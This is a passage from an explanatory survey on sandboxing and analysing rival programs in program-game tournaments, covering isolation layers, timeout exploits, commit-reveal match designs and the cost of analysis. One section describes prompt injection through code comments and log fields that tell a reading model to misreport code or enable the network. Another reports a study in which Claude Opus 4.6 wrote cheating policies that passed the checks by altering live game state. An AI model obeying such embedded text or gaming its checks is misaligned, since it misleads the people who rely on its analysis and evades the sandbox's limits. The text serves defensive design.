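| System-call filter | Every kind of request that isn't on an approved list | Flaws in the approved requests | Little slowdown, but the list has to suit the interpreter |
| gVisor, Google's substitute kernel | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | Flaws in gVisor and in the few requests it passes on | Slows programs that make many system calls, which few strategies do |
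| Small virtual machine, such as Amazon's Firecracker | Any sharing of a kernel, since each machine has its own | Flaws in the virtual machine software or the processor | More memory per match, and a host that supports virtualisation |
| WebAssembly | Everything except the functions that the host hands over | Flaws in the WebAssembly runtime | Python runs noticeably slower and lacks some packages |

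WebAssembly is a format for programs that run on a simulated machine with its own memory. It is hard to place on this scale because its safety depends on the software that simulates the machine. Participants in the Python discussion recommend a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly.

These layers work best in combination. A syntax check alone won't stop a determined author, but it gives entrants a quick error message. It has to make an exception for programs that simulate their opponents, since they need to run other code. *Running Untrusted Python Code* by healeycodes shows how to cap a process's memory, processor time and output file size from Python. The developer suspects that an important limit is still missing, which is a good reason not to rely on limits alone.

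A player can get several layers from one Docker command:

```text
docker run --rm -i \
  --network none --read-only \
  --memory 256m --pids-limit 16 --cpus 1 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 65534:65534 \
  strategy-runner
```

This starts a container from the `strategy-runner` image, which should contain Python and nothing private. The container can't change its own files, and it gets 256 megabytes of memory, 16 processes and one processor. Docker containers can normally reach the internet, so `--network none` turns off network access. The program runs without administrator rights and under Docker's default system-call filter, which is moderately strict. It receives its input as text and prints its move, and Docker deletes the container when it exits. The player still has to kill the container when time runs out, and should read only the first few characters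 of the output.

This is probably enough for a contest among acquaintances on a machine that holds nothing valuable. Someone who runs strangers' code on a machine with passwords or other people's data should add gVisor or a virtual machine.

### What published arenas do

Yang and colleagues run both phases of CodeClash in Docker. Each model edits its program in its own container, and the system then copies all the programs into one arena container for the match. Only logs and results reach the host. The containers protect the host, but the rival programs share a container during the match, so one might try to interfere with another.

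*ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) runs each player's program in its own process, with limits on memory and on time per move. It also restricts access to files and the network, and a violation leads to a forfeit or a penalty. Eighteen models wrote programs for nine games, and the rate of timeouts and runtime errors ranged from 0.07% to 3.40%, depending on the model.

Kumar and colleagues argue that their Core War warriors can't run outside the simulator because they are written in a language that only the simulator understands. Each warrior has at most 100 instructions and 8,000 threads, and each battle has a step limit. Even so, some programs from the language model made numbers grow exponentially to enormous sizes, so the researchers had to add a guard around the simulator. No program had escaped, but a program can still burden the host machine through the arithmetic it makes the simulator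 do.

The weakest protection is to check the code and then run it in a short trial. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models write policies for games in which ten agents share resources. The system rejects code that uses files, the network or other forbidden features, then runs the policy for 50 steps to catch errors, although the real games last 1,000 steps.

Gallego then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write policies that cheat. It produced five, and all passed both checks. The policies received the live game instead of a copy of its state, so they could change the game directly. In a game with nine simple agents, the strongest attack earned 1,000 points instead of 17. One attack also gave the group higher efficiency than any honest policy in the study, so someone who watched only the group's statistics would have judged it a success. Gallego found no sign of such cheating when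 the models were simply trying to improve their scores.

He suggests three standard fixes: give policies a read-only view, compare a fingerprint of the game's state before and after each call, or run the policies in separate processes. Separate processes are easy to use in a program game because a strategy needs only text as input and returns a single letter.

### Timeout rules

Every time limit needs a rule for programs that exceed it, and players can exploit the rule. The table shows the payoffs under four possible rules in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, with the program that ran out of time first:

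| Rule for a timeout | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as defecting | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Counts as cooperating | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Forfeit: 0 for the slow program, 3 for the other | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Mennen's 2013 rule: the slow program is paid as a cooperator, the other as if it had met a defector | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

If a timeout counts as defecting, a program can defect by stalling on purpose. Here is a variation on the strategy with the hidden branch in round 50:

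```python
def patient(opp_moves):
    while len(opp_moves) == 49 and "D" not in opp_moves:
        pass
    return opp_moves[-1] if opp_moves else "C"
```

This strategy never returns D to a player who has always cooperated, and a solver could prove it. But in round 50 it loops forever against such a player, and the referee records a defection. Stalling earns no more than an ordinary defection, but an analyst who looks only for a returned D can miss it. The analyst should treat a timeout as the move the rules assign to it.

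If a timeout counts as cooperating, or loses the game, a defector gains by making the other program run out of time. The defector then gets 5 or 3 points instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. A program can make rivals that simulate it time out if it uses most of its own time before answering, as Quinn's entry did in 2013.

Mennen's rule removes both gains, since a defector gets 1 whether its opponent defects or runs out of time. But a program gets 3 against a cooperator whether it cooperates or stalls, and stalling leaves the cooperator with 0, so an entrant who cares only about rank would rather stall than cooperate.

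Limits in other games create similar incentives. Core War ends in a draw if nobody has won when the steps run out, so a warrior that can't win can still draw by surviving. In ProxyWar, a program that takes more than 45 seconds over a decision is out for the round. Average decision times ranged from 0.003 to 0.3 seconds, so the limit is about 150 times the slowest average. A program written to waste time could take nearly 45 seconds on every move, which would add up to about two and a half hours over 200 rounds.

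### A design for a tournament

An organiser who runs all the programs could use the following procedure:

1. Before the deadline, publish the sandbox, the step limit, the timeout rule, and the SHA-256 digest of a long secret random number.
2. Give each program a fresh sandbox for each match, with no network, no private files and a clock that always shows the same time. Destroy it afterwards.
3. Pass the opponent's source code, the history and a random seed to the program as text. Calculate a separate seed for each program and match from the secret number.
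4. Read back one character. Treat anything other than C or D as a timeout.
5. Keep the scores in a separate process that never loads a player's code.
6. Stop a program after a fixed number of steps, and count a timeout as defecting.
7. After the tournament, publish the secret number so that anyone can replay every match.

The seeds have to stay secret until the programs are final, because entrants who knew them could predict every random choice, and randomising would no longer protect anyone. The digest shows that the organiser didn't pick convenient seeds after seeing the entries. Python also changes the order in which it goes through a set of strings from one run to the next unless its hash seed is fixed, so the sandbox should fix that seed too.

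Limiting steps instead of seconds makes timeouts reproducible, because running time depends on the machine and what else it is doing. Core War can count steps easily because its simulator executes one instruction per warrior in turn, and the MIT Battlecode contest gives its robots a budget of bytecode instructions. Steps are harder to count in ordinary Python, where a counter inside the interpreter may count a call to a C function as one step, however long it takes. If the organiser compiles the whole interpreter to WebAssembly, the runtime can count the instructions inside such functions as well. A limit in seconds is still useful as a backup, but the referee should replay any match that hits it.

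The sandbox should also include the step-limited function for running other programs suggested earlier. If the function can return C, D or "no answer", a program that simulates its rival can decide what to do when the rival stalls. The step limit must leave room for simulations within simulations. If it allows 50 nested runs, two e-grounded Fair Bots rarely exceed it when e is 0.1, but they exceed it in 3 out of 5 chains of simulations when e is 0.01.

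The organiser can test the finished system by playing a program against a copy of itself. Yang and colleagues did this for 25 rounds in each CodeClash game and found that one position had an advantage in Battlecode. They now shuffle the order of the players.

### Two agents without a trusted host

Two agents that meet outside a tournament may have no referee they both trust. They can still run the same match separately and check that they get the same result:

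1. They agree on the exact interpreter, which they identify by its digest, and on the input format, step limit and timeout rule.
2. Each agent writes its program, picks a long random number, and sends the other the SHA-256 digest of the two together.
3. When both digests have arrived, they exchange the programs and numbers and check them against the digests.
4. They combine the two numbers into a seed, from which they calculate all random choices.
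5. Each agent plays the match in its own sandbox, and they compare the results.

The digests stop either agent from changing its program after seeing the other's. The random number hides the program in the meantime, since an agent could otherwise recognise a well-known strategy such as tit-for-tat by computing its digest. Neither agent controls the seed, because each commits to its number before learning the other's. If the agents' results differ, anyone with the published programs and numbers can replay the match to see who is right.

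This procedure has two gaps. First, the agent that reveals its program second can work out the result before doing so, and break off if it doesn't like it. The agents can agree to treat that as a defection, but someone has to enforce the agreement. Second, the agents make the moves themselves, so they can depart from what their programs chose, whereas in Tennenholtz's model a computer carries out the programs' choices. A deposit with a third party would solve both problems, but the agents would have to trust that party.

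### Instructions hidden in the code

Reading a rival's code is risky for a language model because it takes in the code and its own instructions as one stream of text. The rival's author can write a comment addressed to the model, such as an instruction to report that the program is cooperative. An interpreter ignores the comment, but a model may obey it. If a comment misdescribes what the code does, a careful reader can check it against the logic. An instruction is worse because it may change what the model does next, such as which tools it uses or which files it opens.

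The risk is greatest when the same model reads the code and controls the sandbox, because a comment in the code could lead it to turn on the network for the test run. It is safer to fix the sandbox's settings in advance and give the model no way to change them. The model also needs no private files or other tools, and it can answer in a fixed format, such as a table of histories and predicted moves.

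The player can remove comments from the copy that the model reads and run the original in the sandbox. Renaming variables and functions removes more places to hide text, but makes the model somewhat less accurate, as SPARC showed with scrambled programs. Text inside the program itself is harder to remove because the strategy may use it, as the programs that searched for the word "quine" did.

Hostile text can also reach the model after a run, through printed output, error messages and logs. CodeClash copies the match logs into each model's files for the next round, and the BattleSnake log format has a text field called "shout" for each snake. A program could use a field like that to leave a message for the model that reads the log. A player can prevent this by letting only C, D or "no answer" out of the sandbox. Running the program on the real input also exposes many false reports. For example,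 if a model obeyed a comment and predicted cooperation, a run that returns D shows that the prediction was wrong.

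## What the extra analysis costs

Running a rival's program takes processor time, even in a safe sandbox, and reading it uses tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that model providers charge for. The last dispute is over when the added accuracy justifies using these resources. Players who favour a quick read can point out that a one-shot game is worth at most 5 points, while analysis can go on indefinitely. Others can reply that once a model has read the code, most further steps use very little processor time and few tokens.

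### The price of each step

Providers often change their prices, so these estimates use illustrative round numbers: $2 per million tokens a model reads, $10 per million it writes, and 5 cents per processor-hour. The short strategy has 76 lines, which is the average in SPARC, and the large program has 20,000 lines, with ten tokens per line in both.

| Step | Short strategy | Cost | Large program | Cost |
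|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the code | 760 tokens | $0.002 | 200,000 tokens | $0.40 |
| Model reasons about it | 5,000 tokens | $0.05 | 50,000 tokens | $0.50 |
| Model writes 20 test opponents | 3,000 tokens | $0.03 | 3,000 tokens | $0.03 |
| 300 sandbox start-ups | Half a second each | $0.002 | Half a second each | $0.002 |
| 300 test runs | A millisecond each | Almost nothing | Nine seconds each | $0.04 |
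| Solver | One minute | $0.001 | Ten minutes for each of 200 branches | $1.67 |
| Fuzzing | One minute | $0.001 | 24 hours | $1.20 |
| Total | | about $0.09 | | about $3.84 |

Model tokens make up about 95% of the bill for the short strategy, so a player who has paid for the reading can run the tests for little more. For the large program, solving and fuzzing make up three quarters of the bill and take more than two days on one processor.

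Resending the large program at each of an agent's 20 steps raises the cost of reading alone to $8, unless the provider discounts repeated text. Long agent runs do reach such sums. GPT-5.5's attempts to reconstruct a hidden program from its play, for example, cost $7 to $13 each. Test runs also cost money if the rival's program calls a language model. At 5 cents a run, 300 tests cost $15.

Whether nine cents is too much depends on what a point is worth. In the earlier example, a player who only reads loses about 0.21 points per game to mistakes. At a dollar a point, running the code could save up to 21 cents and adds less than a cent to the cost. At a tenth of a cent a point, the whole game is worth at most half a cent, and even reading costs too much unless the player can reuse the result in many games.

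### How many tests to buy

Suppose a player means to cooperate in a one-shot game with a rival whose move a single run can't settle. If the rival defects, the player gets 0 instead of the 3 points of mutual cooperation. After *n* clean tests, the rule of three puts the rival's defection rate below 3/*n*, so the expected loss is at most 3 × 3/*n* = 9/*n* points. If each test costs *c* points, the total is

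*cn* + 9/*n*.

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, at *n* = 3/√*c*, where the total is 6√*c*.

| Cost per test (points) | Best number of tests | Total of test costs and remaining risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 0.0001 | 300 | 0.06 |
| 0.000001 | 3,000 | 0.006 |

The exact number of tests matters little, since running half or twice as many raises the total cost by only a quarter. If each test costs more than about 0.11 points, the total cost exceeds the 2 points that mutual cooperation gains over mutual defection.

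The formula assumes that the tests resemble the real match, so it doesn't cover triggers that the author planted. It also uses a cautious upper bound on the defection rate. A player who starts out treating every defection rate as equally likely will expect a rate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean tests. At 0.0001 points per test, that player should stop after 171 tests, for a total expected loss of 0.034 points from testing and the remaining risk of defection.

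### Tests as a deterrent

A few tests may be enough if the rival's author knows about them in advance. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) includes an example in which an AI agent looks after a user's money. The agent gets 1 for investing the money and 3 for stealing it. The user first runs the agent in one simulation, which the agent can't distinguish from reality, and gives it no money if it steals in the simulation. An agent that steals with probability *s* therefore gets (1 − *s*)(1 + 2*s*) on average, which is highest when *s* is 1/4.

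With *n* simulations the agent gets (1 − *s*)ⁿ(1 + 2*s*), so two simulations are enough to make never stealing (*s* = 0) its best choice. If stealing yields *g* times as much as honesty, *g* − 1 simulations are enough. This deters only an agent that weighs the risk and can't recognise a test. A program that defects because its author was careless won't change its defection rate in response to simulations.

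### Paying to simulate another player

Kovařík and colleagues developed a theory of this trade-off in a 2023 paper. One player, the simulator, can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn the other's exact move, and then makes the best reply. The other player can't tell whether the simulator has done this.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and can entrust it to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would defect, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant.

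They can't settle on Alice always simulating and Bobble always cooperating, because Alice would then save the fee by trusting blindly, and Bobble would start to defect. In equilibrium, each side randomises just enough to leave the other indifferent. If Alice trusts blindly 1 time in 6, defecting earns Bobble 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000, the same as cooperating. If Bobble defects 7% of the time, blind trust costs Alice 7% × $100,000 = $7,000 more than simulating does, which equals the fee. The same reasoning gives the equilibrium at other prices:

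| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Alice trusts blindly | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | Never | Never | Often | $0 | $0 |

Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. Her rate depends on Bobble's payoffs, which the fee doesn't affect, while Bobble's defection rate falls in proportion to the fee. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, except at a finite number of fees where the equilibrium jumps. At any positive fee there is also a second equilibrium, in which Bobble defects so often (at least 72% of the time when the fee is $7,000) that Alice walks out without paying to simulate.

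The model doesn't transfer directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to either move. A player therefore has no reason to analyse a rival whose move is fixed. Analysis is valuable in a program game because the rival's move can depend on the player's program.

### When simulation helps and when it hurts

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games, the effect varies:

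- In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain. If one player wins by guessing the other's number, the other wants simulation to be as expensive as possible.
- Simulation can hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. In one game, the simulator normally gets 2 and the other player 1. If the other player expects to be simulated, it can pick a different move, to which the simulator's best reply gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2.
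- Both players can lose. Two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, with the profits in an account that one of them protects with a password. If the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, the first partner expects theft and never joins.
- Both can prefer a middling price. This happens when the deal is unfair to the simulator without any simulation and unfair to the other player with constant simulation, and either can refuse to play.

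A program that chooses its password at random would keep it safe from an analyst who learns only the probability of each choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this weaker kind of simulation, which is all a player can get from reading or repeatedly running a rival program that uses private random numbers.

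The analysis doesn't help in the basic trust game. In the paper's version, each side gets $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 if it defects. Once she has paid to analyse the robot, Alice will trust it if it cooperates at least 5 times in 6, because she then at least breaks even on the game itself. So Bob has no reason to submit a more cooperative robot than that. But at that rate Alice can't recover her fee, so she doesn't pay for the analysis, and the outcome is the same as without it.

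The analysis becomes worthwhile if Alice can also trust Bob partially, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it defects. She then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he has the robot cooperate just that often, and Alice earns about $5,900 before a fee of $2,000. The 2024 paper also finds benefits in games that combine trust with coordination. But it proves that this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

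### Sharing one simulation

Two players can also share the work of simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that runs both agents before the real game and shows them the result. A single simulation doesn't help, because agents who see its result know they are in the real game and therefore defect. In the recursive version, the device runs another simulation with probability *p* before every game, real or simulated, so any agent may be in a simulation whose result others will see.

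This is provably equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts *p* times as much as the one before. With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects gets 5 if its game is the real one, which has probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise, its defection leads to mutual defection, and it gets 1. Cooperation is stable if 5(1 − *p*) + *p* is at most 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so *p* must be at least 1/2. At that value, the device runs two rounds on average, or four program runs.

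Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared random numbers as a decentralised version of this device, but that version can need far more program runs. A program that counts *T* earlier rounds runs every program, including itself, at each of those rounds, and each of those runs does the same for the rounds before it. With two players, this makes 3ᵀ runs. At e = 0.1, *T* averages 9, which gives 19,683 runs. In about 12% of matches *T* reaches 20, which gives about 3.5 billion runs or more. The device stores its results, so it runs each program only once per round, for an average of 20 runs. An organiser could avoid the repeated runs in the same way by storing results for the programs.

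A fixed cap on the number of simulations would limit the computation but remove the incentive to cooperate. Agents who see the maximum number of simulations know that their game is real, so they defect. Agents one level down expect this and defect as well, as do agents at every level below. Stopping at random avoids the problem. With *p* = 1/2 and no cap, the device runs more than 20 rounds about once in a million games. Kovarik and colleagues leave to future work the case where each simulation lowers the players' payoffs.

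### Opponents who raise the price

The author of the opponent's program can raise or lower the cost of analysing it. The 2024 paper on randomisation points out that a hostile player might obfuscate its program, while one who wants to be trusted might make it easier to understand or even subsidise the analysis. A subsidy has limits, because the analyst is tempted to keep it and do careless work.

An opponent can easily make analysis slower. A program that wastes ten seconds instead of answering in a millisecond makes each test take 10,000 times as much processor time. By the formula above, the player should run 100 times fewer tests, and the total loss from testing and remaining risk becomes 100 times as large. For example, it rises from 0.0006 to 0.06 points as the best number of tests falls from 30,000 to 300. A program can also use a condition that is quick to check but slow to solve. For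 example, its author can compute one hash and make the program defect when a 40-bit number in its input has that digest. A player who tries a million numbers per second needs almost 13 days to search them all.

The game's time limit caps the damage from slow code, and the hash condition hardly slows a run on the player's own source.

### Refusing to cooperate above a budget

The player can also set a budget and defect against any program it hasn't cleared within that budget. This shifts the burden back to opponents who write obscure code. DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate, is the formal version of this strategy. Critch and colleagues observe that an agent still acts when its analysis reaches no conclusion, so every budget needs a default move.

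A larger budget doesn't make it safe to cooperate by default. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DUPOC exploits its mirror image CUPOD, which cooperates by default, at every budget the two programs share.

The strict default harms honest but complicated programs. Suppose a share *h* of the programs over budget would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, and the rest always defect. Cooperating with all of them earns 3*h* on average, while refusing earns 1, so refusing is better only if fewer than a third are honest. If 90% are honest, the player loses 1.7 points per match by refusing, and each honest author loses 2. The simulated party also has the most to lose in the trust game if it is too expensive to check. Bobble's gain stays at $25,000 until the fee passes $20,000, then drops to nothing.

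A hard cut-off also treats nearly identical programs very differently. Computational Complexity's *Discounted Time* (2008) objects to time limits that make an hour acceptable and 61 minutes a failure. The gradual discount in Fortnow's version of program games avoids this. A player could also do more analysis when the stakes are higher.

Honest authors can reduce the analyst's work by submitting a shorter program or attaching a machine-checkable proof that it never defects first. Finding such a proof may take a lot of work, but checking it takes only one pass. These proofs suit iterated games better than one-shot games, where the author would have to prove something about an opponent's program without having seen it.

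Over repeated games, a player can also check a trusted rival less often. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as reduced monitoring and finds that it promotes cooperation most where the temptation to defect is large. But *Trust or Check?* (2026) simulated 100 users and 100 creators of AI systems as learning agents, and found that as monitoring became more expensive, more users learned to trust blindly and creators cooperated less. A player who can see the source can avoid blind trust with little computation by comparing the source's digest with last round's and analysing the program again only if the digest has changed.

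An experimenter could find out how much analysis is worth paying for by plotting each player's lost points against the money it spent, separately for short, slow and obfuscated rival programs. If the losses stopped falling after one reading and one run, larger budgets would be wasted. If they kept falling only for obfuscated programs, the player could start with a small budget and increase it when a condition is still unexplained after the first reading.
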